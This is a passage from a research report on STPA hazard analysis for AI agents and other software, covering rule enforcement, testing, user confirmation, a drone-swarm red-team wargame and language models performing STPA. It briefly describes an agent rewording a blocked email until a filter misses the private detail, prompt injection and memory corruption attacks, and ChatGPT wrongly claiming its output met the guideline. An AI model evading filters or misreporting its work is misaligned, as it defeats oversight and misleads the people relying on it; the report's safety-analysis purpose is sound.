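The search is exhaustive, but only up to a chosen size. An agent with three tools can make 363 different sequences of one to five calls, counting only which tool each call uses. The analyser would cover all of them, with every combination of data and labels that the model allows, whereas a tester might try a few dozen. It would not check sequences of six calls. The Alloy project's FAQ describes the analyser as a "refuter" rather than a "prover" and warns that a statement may be false even if the search finds no counterexample.

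Alloy users accept this because of the small scope hypothesis, which Momtahan's *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* describes as the idea that "most bugs occur at small enough scopes to be checked". This seems plausible for the calendar agent, whose known leak takes only a few calls. Sometimes a proof can replace the hypothesis. Momtahan's *A Simple Small Model Theorem for Alloy* calculates a threshold size for certain kinds of data that the system only passes along, stores and compares for equality. If no counterexample exists at the threshold, allowing more items of that kind will not produce one. Doshi and colleagues give neither the size of their search nor such a threshold.

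*LEANGUARD* (2026) proves that its rule checker reaches the correct verdict on every possible history of tool calls, with no limit on length. The verdict is correct only for the rule as written, and that rule may itself be wrong.

Even a larger search would miss one kind of leak, because the Alloy model counts the user's confirmation as a mitigation. If the user approves the revealing email without reading it, the sequence passes the check. The analyser therefore showed only that private data does not get out without the user's approval.

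### Where the guarantee can fail

The check covers a model of the agent, so its result applies to a real agent only if the labels are correct, the software intercepts every call, and somebody foresaw the unsafe flow.

Labels based on attendance are wrong when the user types "moved because of my clinic visit" into the work meeting's own description, which Bob is entitled to read. Catching this requires software that understands the sentence. Ray separates rules that software can check against known facts, such as a daily limit on transfers, from rules that only a fallible judge can apply, such as "never email personal information to an unapproved recipient". The policy language in *Sapien* (2026) passes conditions of the second kind to a language model. This is sensible, but the rule is then only as reliable as that model. Designers can make the software refuse a call when a label is missing,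 as the checker in *LEANGUARD* does with missing data, but this doesn't catch wrong labels.

Interception fails when information can leave by another route. Many calendar programs send their own notices when an event changes, bypassing the agent's email tool. An agent that can run code or use a browser has many more routes, which is one reason to give an agent as few tools as its job allows.

The privacy rule for the calendar agent also seems to miss an information flow. It restricts what the agent may put in an email, but the agent can also send Bob information by updating the meeting. If it adds the reason for the change to the meeting's description, Bob can read about the appointment in his own calendar. The software would intercept that call but allow it, because the rule covers only the email tool. Doshi and colleagues object to filters based on language models partly because somebody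 has to anticipate the problem first. Fixed rules have the same weakness, although STPA gives analysts a systematic way to look for such problems. An analyst who split the event update by content, as the previous section did for the email, would probably find this leak.

### From a feasibility model to working software

Doshi and colleagues left the software for intercepting real tool calls to future work. Three of them took part in a later study that put rules around working tools but did not implement the compulsory labels. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules for three simulated agents, which book flights, assist drivers and manage medical records.

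Some of the rules for the medical agent came from STPA. An automated tool running GPT-5 produced 5,138 candidate requirements, too many to implement. The researchers sampled 4% of them, had a model merge these, and sampled again. After splitting and removing duplicates, 38 remained. The researchers added these to 50 that a model had written without STPA, then set aside 31 of the combined 88 as out of scope. No medical expert or safety engineer judged the results.

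Hong and colleagues judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 (74%) of the 126 requirements in scope for the three agents. The share was lowest for the medical agent, at 34 of 57. Nearly all of the 93 needed only a simple check, such as whether the person cancelling a ticket owns it. Only five needed a sequencing or information-flow rule. Both of the calendar agent's rules are of this kind, so they are harder to enforce than most of the rules in the study.

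The requirements that code could not enforce concerned tone, invented information, the order of a conversation, and common sense. For example, one rule forbids the airline agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, but code cannot reliably detect whether a customer has asked. Developers can substitute a cruder rule that keeps the compensation tool locked until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce this rule, but a customer who writes "I want my money back" would get no compensation.

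Hong and colleagues then ran the agents with and without the checks. In both conditions the agents had the full rules in their instructions.

| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
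| Medical records with a manipulative user, GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

With the checks on, violations fell to zero because the same code defines a violation and blocks it. The agents also did not become less useful, which is more informative. The gains in the last two rows with success rates were statistically significant, but the airline agent's gains were too small to be. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked call returns an error message explaining the problem, so the agent can try something safer. Both models are now old, and newer ones probably break fewer rules without the checks.

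Other research is less encouraging about usefulness. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which enforcement intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. After an unsafe action is blocked, the agent still has to find a safe way to complete the task. If a blocked calendar agent can't come up with a discreet email, Bob is left waiting at noon, which is also on the list of hazards.

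*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) comes closest to the calendar's privacy rule. It tests an agent that can email files, where each file has a secrecy level and each recipient has a clearance. One policy compares the file's secrecy level with the recipient's clearance. The other lets the agent read anything, but blocks its email once both untrusted text and sensitive data have entered its context. None of the five attacks succeeded under either policy, though five is a small number. Defences designed only against attackers can also miss accidental leaks. The second policy would have allowed the leak of the medical appointment, because no untrusted text was involved.

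### Tests for a system that answers questions

When a system only answers questions, the person who reads the answer takes the action, so software has no harmful tool call to intercept and testing matters more. Charnetzki and Pomales developed their hazard analysis of RAG systems at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to help the US Defense Department plan this kind of testing.

They found that even experts struggle to produce a sufficiently complete list of hazards from a "blank page", and that long lists overwhelm the managers and users who have to set priorities. To address both problems, they propose a reusable reference model, a diagram of the path from query to harm that marks where hazards arise and where safeguards could stop them. Each of their six critical hazard scenarios includes questions to help a team adapt it to its own system.

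AI specialists use the questions to rate the technical risk, and people who know the mission rate the impact. The ratings for the fictional intelligence analyst were as follows.

| Scenario | Technical risk | Mission impact |
|---|---|---|
| Output of unacceptable quality goes undetected | High | High |
| A malicious user obtains malicious content | High | Moderate |
| The user relies on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate |
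| The user cannot correct poor output | Low | High |
| The user puts the system to unauthorised use | Low | Moderate |
| The system gives unacceptable content in reply to an innocent question | Low | Low |

The ranking helps a team decide where to spend its testing time, but dropping the bottom rows would be risky. The calendar agent's leak belongs in the last row, because leaks of sensitive information count as unacceptable content in the reference model. The rating for that row depends partly on whether users' inputs are likely to touch on sensitive topics. For a personal calendar they plainly are, so a team analysing one should rate the row much higher. The *STPA Handbook* also warns that engineers often wrongly dismiss hazards early in a project as marginal or extremely unlikely.

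Charnetzki and Pomales assign tests at up to four levels, depending on how much access the testers have. The top-rated scenario, undetected poor output, has tests at all four.

| Level | What it covers | Test for undetected poor output |
|---|---|---|
| System | The user and the software together | User tests of the safeguards that should reveal bad output |
| Capability | The RAG software as a whole | Whether answers are correct and relevant |
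| Component | Retrieval and text generation separately | Whether retrieval finds the right passages, and whether the answer stays faithful to them |
| Model | The language model and the embedding model | Published benchmarks and documentation on performance and hallucination |

Comparing test results across levels can help locate a fault. Suppose the analyst asks about a competitor's plans and the system retrieves a report that a newer one has replaced. The answer may be faithful to the old report and still be wrong. It then passes the component test of faithfulness but fails the test of correctness, and these results together point to a fault in retrieval or the document collection instead of the language model.

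Only the system-level test covers whether errors go undetected. The other three measure how often the output is poor. If 2% of answers are wrong and users notice none of them, more errors get through than if 10% are wrong and users notice nine in ten. A team could measure detection directly by planting known errors among the answers and counting how many users catch with and without the safeguards. Charnetzki and Pomales propose testing with and without the safeguards but report no results.

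### Asking the user

When software can't decide something, the obvious solution is to ask the user to confirm. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) calls approval gates for irreversible actions pragmatic, but notes that they add cost and slow the system. Users can tire of these requests and approve drafts unread, so Doshi and colleagues want the software to ask only when a decision could lead to an actual loss.

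How well this works again depends on the labels. If the calendar tool marks most titles as "unsure", the user gets a question about nearly every email and the fatigue returns. Designers could reduce the number of questions by letting the user label a whole category at once, for example by marking everything from a particular clinic as private. They should also measure how often and how quickly users approve emails, because a user who has approved 200 in a row at two seconds each is probably not reading them.

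Before the leak, the agent asked the user only about the new time, so the content of a confirmation question matters as well as its frequency. Hong and colleagues recommend that fixed code, not the language model, trigger the confirmation. For the calendar agent, that code could show the user the exact email and its recipients, so the user would not have to rely on the agent's description of its plan.

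Confirmation also suits some UCAs better than others. The user knows whether a meeting can move, so asking them to confirm is reasonable for UCA-4. Users are poor at checking whether the email gives the right room number, but software can compare it with the calendar every time. The *STPA Handbook* criticises projects that find design flaws late and then expect operators to detect and fix the consequences.

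### Choosing between a rule, a test and a question

| Approach | What it can show | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | No intercepted call broke the rule as written | A label is wrong, information takes another route, or nobody wrote the necessary rule |
| Testing | How often the system went wrong in the cases tried | The harmful case was not among them, or the system has changed since |
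| Confirmation | A person accepted this particular action | The person did not read the question, or the question left out the harmful part |

Runtime enforcement should come first when even one violation is unacceptable and software can recognise it, because passing tests cannot rule out a rare failure and a persistent attacker needs to succeed only once. Tests work better for constraints about meaning, such as whether an email hints at an illness, because there is no exact rule to enforce.

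Testers should run the agent with its rules switched on. Ray shows that once blocking influences what the agent proposes next, error rates measured with the rules off may not predict what happens with them on. For example, if a filter blocks a calendar agent's first email because it contains a private detail, the agent may reword the sentence until the filter no longer recognises the detail.

Testers should also look for the hazard, not just for broken rules. The calendar agent passes if a tester checks only that the software blocks emails that leak information. A tester who reads everything that reaches Bob, including the meeting description, would find the leak that no rule covered.

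## Checking what a finished analysis has missed

Rules and tests guard only against problems that somebody wrote down, and nobody had listed the calendar agent's leak through the meeting's description. A reviewer therefore has to look for missing entries, and needs something to compare the analysis with to find them.

*Coverage* is the share of a stated reference set, such as a list of hazards, UCAs or attacks, that an analysis found. The percentage means little without the reference set. An analysis that predicted nine of the last ten incidents has 90% coverage of those incidents but may still have missed most of what could happen next. Nobody has a full list of the ways a system can cause harm, so nobody can show that an analysis is complete. In practice, the reference set comes from a second team, an attack exercise, a different method or later incidents.

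### A second team

The most direct check is to give a second team the same description of the system and have it work without seeing the first team's results. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes this as a test of repeatability, or whether different analysts get the same results from the same method. The paper did not run the test, but it explains that differences are likely to start in the control structure, because analysts with different perspectives draw it differently and every later step depends on it. A reviewer with two analyses should therefore compare the control structure diagrams before the lists of UCAs. If only one team drew the user as a controller, only that team will have found UCAs such as the user carelessly approving a revealing email.

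Two independent lists also give a rough estimate of how many scenarios both teams missed. Suppose one team finds 40 loss scenarios, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found half of all scenarios, the total is 60. The two lists together contain 50, so both teams missed about 10. Ecologists estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping in the same way. The estimate is probably too low for a hazard analysis, because a scenario that is obvious to one team tends to be obvious to the other, which inflates the overlap.

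Some disagreement between teams is noise. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) examined how consistently analysts using STPA and two other methods reproduced their own results, and how well those results matched a reference set. STPA identified the most risks, but its reliability and validity were only weak to moderate. The other two methods did no better, and the differences between the three were not statistically significant. If analysts do not fully agree with their own earlier work, a second team will find new entries even when the first was competent.

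STPA did better in a later comparison, *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*. McCormack, Read and colleagues (2023) had four analysts each apply a different method to an imaginary workplace, and scored the results against a benchmark analysis. STPA had the highest hit rate, meaning the share of benchmark risks it found, and the second-lowest rate of false alarms. But with only one analyst per method, nobody can tell whether the method or the analyst explains the results. The scoring also counts a real risk as a false alarm if the benchmark lacks it, which is a problem for anyone looking for omissions.

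### The drone wargame

An attack exercise replaces the second team with people who try to make the system fail. In March 2026, Walsh and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute reported a wargame of this kind, in which both sides used STPA-Sec.

The system is a swarm of drones guarding the perimeter of a military base. One human operator states what the swarm should do, and a language-model agent turns this into mission commands, which reach the drones through a tool server. The agent also sends status reports and alerts to the operator. A computer vision model looks for people and objects in the sensor data, and a separate flight control system flies the drones.

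The defending team knew the design and followed the usual four steps. The attacking team did not know it and had to adapt them.

| Step | Defending team | Attacking team |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | List losses and hazards | Choose the losses and hazards to bring about |
| Control structure | Draw the system's control structure | Work out what any such system would have to do |
| UCAs | List the UCAs | List UCAs from incomplete knowledge |
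| Scenarios | List attacks, and favour defences that work against several | List attacks, favour those that would work on several designs, and note what reconnaissance they need |

In the second step, the attackers inferred five responsibilities from the swarm's purpose: planning the mission, avoiding obstacles and other aircraft, turning the plan into actions, keeping each drone stable and on its route, and recognising what is worth reporting. All five existed in the real design, so hiding the design did not hide its main functions from these attackers.

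The two teams named the same four losses in different orders. The defenders listed life, equipment, the mission and sensitive information, while the attackers listed sensitive information, the mission, life and equipment. Their hazards also matched closely, although the defenders divided some more finely. Both teams listed drones flying too close to aircraft or to the ground, faulty detection, exposed data, and a drone in enemy hands. The defenders missed one hazard that the attackers listed, a drone becoming uncontrollable. A strict reader of the *STPA Handbook* might call this a cause of the other hazards, but listing it draws attention to radio links and fail-safes in a way that "too close to the ground" does not.

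The attackers then produced 21 potential attacks.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Was the attack relevant to the actual system? | 20 | 1 |
| Had the defenders anticipated it? | 10 | 11 |
| Did it at least partly succeed? | 10 | 11 |

Walsh and colleagues work through three attacks meant to cause the same UCA, in which a drone gives no alert although an unidentified person is present. The first, an impersonation attack, failed because the defenders had included a way to identify friendly forces. The second tried to deceive the vision model, and only practical tests could show whether the countermeasures the defenders had considered would work. The third was a diversion, which succeeded and for which the defenders had prepared nothing. The remaining attacks include interfering with navigation and communications, overloading the operator, and exploiting safety features. Only two of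 the attacks they name, prompt injection and memory corruption, are clearly aimed at the language model. A review confined to the language model would have missed nearly all the others.

If the attackers' list is the reference set, the defenders covered 10 out of 21 attacks, or just under half. The published totals don't show how many of the successful attacks were unanticipated. An attack that succeeds because nobody thought of it exposes a gap in the analysis that needs filling, but if the defenders foresaw the attack, the analysis was right and the defence needs strengthening.

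The teams agreed closely on losses and hazards, but the large gaps were in the scenarios. Walsh and colleagues point out that hazards do not depend on how a system is built, which would explain the pattern. Two groups that know nothing about a drone's software can agree that it must not hit the ground, but a scenario depends on details such as which sensor sends data to which controller and how the drone responds to uncertainty. A second team with only a day would therefore do better to write scenarios for the worst unsafe control actions (UCAs) than to rewrite the list of losses.

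This conclusion needs some caution, because the agreement on losses may have come partly from shared habits. Both teams thought in STPA's terms and worked on a familiar military task. Someone who lives near the base might have named the surveillance of passers-by as a loss. One of the attacks even aims to damage reputation, which appears on neither team's list of losses. (It may be the one that was not relevant.)

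The evidence also comes from one exercise at one institute, with outcomes judged largely on paper. No team defended the swarm with another method, so the result cannot show whether STPA-Sec prepared the defenders better than an ordinary security review would have. Walsh and colleagues make the more modest claim that wargaming shows which defences need practical testing. For the attack on the vision model, for example, the exercise ended with a specific experiment to run.

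Attackers can prove that a gap exists but not that none remain. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft, warns against treating red teaming as safety benchmarking and concludes that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. The 48% success rate in the wargame reflects one group of attackers' ideas, so it does not predict how often another group would succeed.

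### Comparison with another method

Two STPA teams may miss the same hazards because of STPA itself. A method with a different starting point can reveal them. One such method is FMEA, which starts from the parts or steps that might fail. The closest comparison on generative AI is *Beyond the ML Model*, in which Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both methods to a text-to-image system for artists. They drew on workshops, interviews and published documents, analysed three stages separately, and did not alter either method to look for social or ethical harm.

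| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | UCAs from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with filters on its input and output | 14 | 16 |
| A filmmaker's use of the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

Neither method produced more than the other, although the equal totals are a coincidence. The two lists overlapped. Both included a filter meant to remove foreign languages. The filter also removes new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups, so the finished model serves artists from those groups badly.

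STPA identified additional faults in how teams work together. For example, the team responsible for ethical requirements may deliver them too late for the product team to build the filters, or the product team may set the model's limits without ever seeing what the output filter blocks. FMEA covered the six filtering steps more thoroughly by considering whether each might remove too little, too much or nothing. FMEA is useful for finding a badly set threshold, while STPA is more likely to show that nobody told the engineers what the threshold should be.

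The study demonstrates the methods rather than ranking them. The same lead author carried out all six analyses with the same information, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to another. Rismani and colleagues call their lists non-exhaustive and note that none of the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The number of entries in each list also depends on how finely the analyst divides them. The study is most useful for showing what kinds of fault each method identified.

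Outside generative AI, *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared the methods more rigorously. In the experiment, 21 students at the University of Stuttgart were trained in fault trees, FMEA and STPA, and used them to derive safety requirements for software. STPA was the most effective but took the most time. Because the students were beginners in all three methods, the experiment avoids the problem of enthusiasts testing their favourite, but it cannot show what experts would achieve.

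An analysis can also miss hazards because its control structure is too coarse. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compared ordinary STPA with an extension, DeepSTPA, which adds control actions from a machine-learning component's development and from its detailed inner workings. Ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA found, but DeepSTPA took more time and effort. The difference is unsurprising because DeepSTPA models the system in more detail, but it still gives reviewers a reason to ask whether a missing hazard reflects a weakness of STPA or a component that was modeled in too little detail.

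Studies in other fields mostly recommend using several methods. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* concludes that STPA and FMEA focus on distinct aspects of risk and can identify different causes and remedies. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* cites two comparisons for autonomous ships that favoured STPA. It also cites a study that found advantages and disadvantages in every method it tried on automatic car brakes, and another that judged STPA better than the method it was compared with for mobile robots but still recommended using both.

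The evidence is more limited for systems built on language models. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case and found causal factors that unstructured analysis may miss. No controlled study seems to have had separate teams apply STPA, FMEA and unstructured review to the same language-model system.

### Comparison with later incidents

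An analysis can be checked against past incidents, the only reference set that doesn't depend on what someone imagined could go wrong. The engineers who keep Google's services running have published the most about this check. None of the systems below is built on a language model, but they are all pure software, which makes them more like language-model systems than aircraft are.

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) uses STPA to explain a 2021 outage. A program at Google reduces the computing quota of any service that regularly uses less than its share. The program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and scheduled a matching cut. It delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could object, but no message about it reached anyone, and the cut caused the outage. In STPA terms, the UCA is reducing a quota below what the service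 needs, and the causes are two faults in feedback, one between programs and one between the software and its engineers. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that engineers had concentrated on the program's calculation and understood the feedback much less well.

The explanation is convincing, but explaining a known outage is easier than predicting one, because the analyst already knows where to look. A stronger test uses an analysis dated before the incident. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) reports that STPA has several times identified critical flaws at Google weeks before those flaws led to a major outage. This is good evidence that the method can find real problems, although finding them did not prevent the outages. The paper does not give the number of outages that occurred in analysed systems without any warning from STPA, so readers cannot calculate what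 share of outages the method catches.

Prevented incidents are even harder to count. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes software that copies road closures from an outside supplier to Google Maps. The supplier sends a complete list each time, and the software publishes only the differences from the previous list. If an attempt to publish the closure of 25th Street fails, the closure is still on both the old list and the next one, so the software finds no difference and never tries again. Google Maps keeps showing drivers that the street is open, even though every component works as designed. The engineers found the flaw with STPA and corrected it, so the incident never happened and cannot appear in any record.

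If engineers fix what an analysis finds, the incidents that still occur will mostly be ones it missed, so judging it by the share of later incidents it foresaw will make a useful analysis look worse than it was. To correct for this, a company could record three numbers for each system it analyses: flaws found and fixed, flaws found but not fixed before an incident, and incidents the analysis had not foreseen. Checking an analysis against later incidents is also slow, and nobody should want to wait for data on the most serious losses.

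### What an analysis costs

The reasonable amount of checking depends partly on how much work the original analysis took. Published figures vary widely. *STPA for program management* (Ram and Holthaus, 2025) describes one of the smaller analyses, of a Google programme that selects training material about generative AI for employees. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months.

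| Analysis | Reported effort | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Google's pilot study, as Mylius describes it | Two engineers, part-time for five months | Defects whose early repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents |
| Several of Google's most complex systems (Falzone and Treynor Sloss) | Engineer-weeks per analysis | Hundreds of scenarios in all |
| Google's road closure software (Thomas and colleagues) | 26 engineer hours | Seven critical design flaws |
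| Google's training programme (Ram and Holthaus) | About 50 hours | Clearer goals and responsibilities, and ways to improve support from leaders |
| Text-to-image system (Rismani and colleagues) | 10 to 12 hours per stage | 9 to 22 UCAs per stage |

These figures are not directly comparable. The last row leaves out the interviews and workshops, and the 26 hours may count only the software engineers and not the STPA experts who guided them. Ram and Holthaus acknowledge that their analysis was not exhaustive. Most of the figures come from people who promote STPA inside their company, and a project that spent months and found nothing would be less likely to appear in a conference talk. Still, a useful first analysis of a modest system seems to take days or weeks.

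A company that budgets for the hours of analysis but not for training may have nobody able to do the analysis. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that the hardest thing to teach was how much detail to leave out of a control structure, and that two days were not enough to teach it. Google later offered a three-day workshop on the whole method. Places filled within days, but only about half of those who registered came, and most of those who came never tried STPA on their own systems. Control structures at Google typically have only 10 to 15 boxes, and the difficulty lies in choosing what each box should stand for.

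### Faults in the work itself

Sometimes an analysis misses hazards because the team did not really carry out the method. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026), presented at the STAMP workshop in March 2026, describes an audit of such a case. The US government had funded a multi-year project to apply STPA to an information system whose failures would have serious consequences. The engineers were experienced and highly educated, but the project was not producing what its sponsor expected.

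The auditors examined the control structures, hazards, UCAs, scenarios and constraints, and interviewed the team and the people around it. They assessed the work against J3307, an STPA standard that the engineering body SAE published in March 2025, scoring each of 70 items from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (fully addressed).

| Score | Number of items |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |
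| Not applicable | 2 |

The team had used STPA's vocabulary without doing most of the activities behind it, and some of the work it did complete lacked the evidence the standard expects. Thomas and Young name three contributing factors: the team had no formal training in STPA, no plan for who would take part or when to review the results, and no experienced facilitator to control scope, pace and quality. They report that the US Air Force, by contrast, trained a team and applied STPA in one to two weeks before the flight test of an aircraft flown by AI.

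The scores are perhaps harsher than the team deserves, since the standard did not exist until March 2025. Thomas and Young recommend training, facilitators, certification for important projects, and formal approval by a lead STPA engineer. Thomas helped develop STPA and teaches it, and Young created STPA-Sec and works as a consultant, so both have an interest in this advice. They say the standard helped explain a lack of progress that people might otherwise have attributed to "STPA doesn't work". That is fair here, because the team had skipped most of the method. But if every disappointing analysis counts as badly executed, no result could count against STPA. Only teams that follow the standard and still miss things can provide a fair test.

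An audit of this kind also doesn't measure coverage. A team could score 3 on every item and still miss the attack that matters, which an untrained team might find by chance. But when the score is low, a reviewer has reason not to conclude much from a short list of hazards.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer with a few days and no second team can still learn a good deal. The list begins with the cheapest checks.

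- Ask who led the analysis, what training they had, how many hours it took and what they left out on purpose.
- Check the date, and find out which models, tools and permissions have changed since then.
- Show the control structure to someone who works with the system every day. Ask which people, tools and routes for information are missing.
- Choose three requirements and trace each back to a loss. Then choose the worst loss and trace it forwards to see whether any requirement prevents it.
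- Count the UCAs that belong to people and organisations. If nearly all of them concern the language model, the analysis is probably too narrow.
- Read ten loss scenarios. Each should explain how several causes combine, and some should describe a sound control action that never took effect.
- Take five incidents from similar systems and look for each one in the analysis.
- Give two or three of the most serious UCAs to someone who has not seen the scenarios, and ask for new ones. Include a person who thinks like an attacker.
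- For every gap, record whether the analysts missed the problem or found it and nobody fixed it.

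## How well language models carry out STPA

An STPA takes trained people days or weeks, so teams have a reason to hand some of the work to a language model. Researchers have been trying this since 2023. The models did fairly well at writing unsafe control actions (UCAs) after people had defined the hazards and drawn the control structure, but they did badly when they had to do those earlier steps themselves. Almost all the trials used models that are now several generations old, and the few results from 2026 suggest that stronger models do better.

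### Completing an analysis that people have framed

The earliest trial required few decisions from the language model. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) studied a water heater whose controller switches a heating element on and off to keep the water at a set temperature. They used the 9 January version of ChatGPT, which they describe as running GPT-3.

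They first described the heater to ChatGPT, listing its parts, the connections between them, some assumptions, and the hazard, which was water leaving the tank at more than 90 degrees Celsius. They called the hazard a "dangerous event" because the model might have learned other definitions of "hazard". They also stated that there were no other dangerous events. Without that sentence, ChatGPT brought up others, such as the water freezing.

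Diemert and Weber then asked one question for each combination of control action and guideword, for example whether opening the inflow valve too early could overheat the water. Every question could be answered with a yes or no, but ChatGPT always gave reasons as well. They repeated this for two more complicated heaters with valves and further feedback, and asked 78 questions in all. They themselves marked every word of the replies as useful, correct but useless, or wrong.

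| Version of the heater | Questions | Useful words | Correct but useless | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 6 | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| Middle | 28 | 44% | 39% | 17% |
| Most complex | 44 | 28% | 36% | 36% |

Of the replies, 64% contained something useful and 59% contained something wrong, so many contained both. In one reply, ChatGPT correctly said that opening the inflow valve too early would not overheat the water, but wrongly added that the valve has no effect on the temperature of the water leaving the tank. Incoming water can cool the tank, so an analyst who used ChatGPT's explanation in a loss scenario would misdescribe the heater.

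The trend in the table is discouraging, because even the most complex heater is far simpler than most systems that need a hazard analysis. However, Diemert and Weber think their scores may understate ChatGPT's value, because reading its reasons, including the bad ones, prompted them to think of points it had not raised.

In later trials, models wrote the UCAs themselves. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, cites a 2024 study by Charalampidou and colleagues in which about half of GPT-4's UCAs needed an expert to correct them. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* points out that each prompt in that study contained only one control action, so the model could not consider the whole system.

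In the framework's own trial, GPT-4o received an image of the full control structure, along with losses, hazards and sample UCAs. The system was the aircraft wheel brake example from the *STPA Handbook*. GPT-4o received one prompt for 50 UCAs and another for 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA then sorted the results into Diemert and Weber's three categories.

| Result | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
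|---|---|---|---|
| UCAs | 39 (78%) | 6 (12%) | 5 (10%) |
| Loss scenarios | 49 (98%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |

The score for UCAs is plausible. One UCA has the autobrake controller braking during the takeoff roll, which names a controller, an action and a context that makes the action dangerous. But the Handbook works through UCAs for the same brakes, and the paper acknowledges that GPT-4o may have seen this material in training. The 78% is also a share of the UCAs the model wrote. Nobody counted the ones it missed, so the figure doesn't measure coverage.

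The 98% for loss scenarios is much harder to accept. The prompt's list of hazards included some from the Handbook's other examples, such as a satellite and a nuclear power plant, and 22 of the 50 scenarios lead to hazards unrelated to the brakes. The annotators marked all 22 as correct and useful, including "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection."

The paper defends these scores by arguing that a loss scenario may lead straight to a hazard without a UCA. That is true, but the paper also defines an incorrect scenario as one that does not pertain to the system or its environment, and a satellite's radio is unrelated to an aircraft's brakes. Counting the 22 as incorrect leaves 27 useful scenarios, or 54%. Even that may be too high, because each of the five scenarios printed in the paper gives a single fault as the cause, such as a broken wing or an autopilot malfunction,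 and the Handbook warns against writing scenarios this way.

GPT-4o did better at a smaller task, deciding which hazards can lead to which losses. In 75 pairs from five Handbook examples, it found every link that Leveson and Thomas had recorded. It also proposed others, some of which seem right. For example, the Handbook's radiation therapy analysis does not link the needless exposure of a non-patient to the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient", although it plainly should. In the radiation therapy example, only half of the links GPT-4o proposed matched the Handbook's. Someone would have to check the extra ones, but each check takes seconds, and a missing link can lead analysts to overlook a requirement.

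### How much the people contribute

In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (preprint 2023, journal version 2025), Qi, Zhao and colleagues compared different ways of dividing STPA between people and ChatGPT, at about the time ChatGPT moved to GPT-4. They chose two systems for which human experts had already published an STPA: automatic emergency braking in cars, and software that adjusts customers' electricity use to prices and supply. Two independent teams of experts checked the results. The comparison covered STPA only as far as identifying unsafe control actions (UCAs).

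| Arrangement | What the experts did | UCAs compared with the published analysis |
|---|---|---|
| One request | They named the system and the method, then took whatever came back | Some new ones, but some published ones missing |
| Step by step | They asked for each step in turn without questioning the answers | All the published ones, and some new ones |
| Step by step with revision | They analysed each answer and used their own knowledge to write the next question | All the published ones, and the best result overall |

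In the second arrangement, asking for one step at a time helped even when nobody corrected the answers. The third gave the best results but took the most time and skill. Qi and colleagues conclude that experts working with ChatGPT in this way may outperform experts alone. Their comparison does not really test this, because the experts in the third arrangement had a second chance to think about a system that others had already analysed. A fairer test would give another team the same time without ChatGPT.

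The published braking analysis is also a weak baseline. It lists an inaccurate or delayed sensor signal as a hazard, although the Handbook's rules make that a cause in one component rather than a hazard. One of its UCAs is that braking for too long or too short a time causes a hazard, with no context given. A model can match entries this general without understanding much about the car.

Qi and colleagues next tested whether a more detailed control structure made ChatGPT less accurate. They asked about 54 control actions from simple, medium and complex diagrams, and found no significant difference in the number or share of correct UCAs. Only five of the actions came from simple diagrams, so the test could easily have missed a difference of two UCAs per action. That may be why the result seems to contradict the water heater study. The questions in the two studies also differed. Whether a particular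 valve can overheat the water depends on everything else in the heater, while an analyst can list ways for a braking command to go wrong without knowing much about the rest of the car.

Qi and colleagues also compared three ways of wording the request for the electricity system: a plain question, the question with general prompting advice added (such as telling ChatGPT that it is a safety expert), and a template that asked for each part of a UCA. The template raised the share of correct UCAs by nine percentage points over the plain question, but it produced on average 1.5 fewer correct UCAs per control action than the general advice. They suggest that narrow instructions make the model more conservative. For an analyst looking for UCAs that colleagues have missed, the longer list from the general advice is probably worth the extra errors, provided somebody has time to remove them.

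### Two hazards in two hours

In 2024, Thomas tested ChatGPT on a communications satellite. He uploaded the Handbook, which states the rules for hazards and gives examples, and asked in one plain sentence for the satellite's losses and hazards. The model is identified in the slides only as "the newest ChatGPT".

The first list of hazards included many component failures, such as "Thermal Control System Malfunction", and none of the hazards met the Handbook's definition or followed its wording. Thomas asked ChatGPT again, specifying that the system was the satellite. The new list included "Satellite's onboard processing unit fails to execute command and control operations correctly", which is still a component failure with the word "satellite" added at the front. ChatGPT's reply also included the claim that the new hazards followed the STPA guideline.

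For comparison, Thomas gives three hazards from earlier analyses by people:
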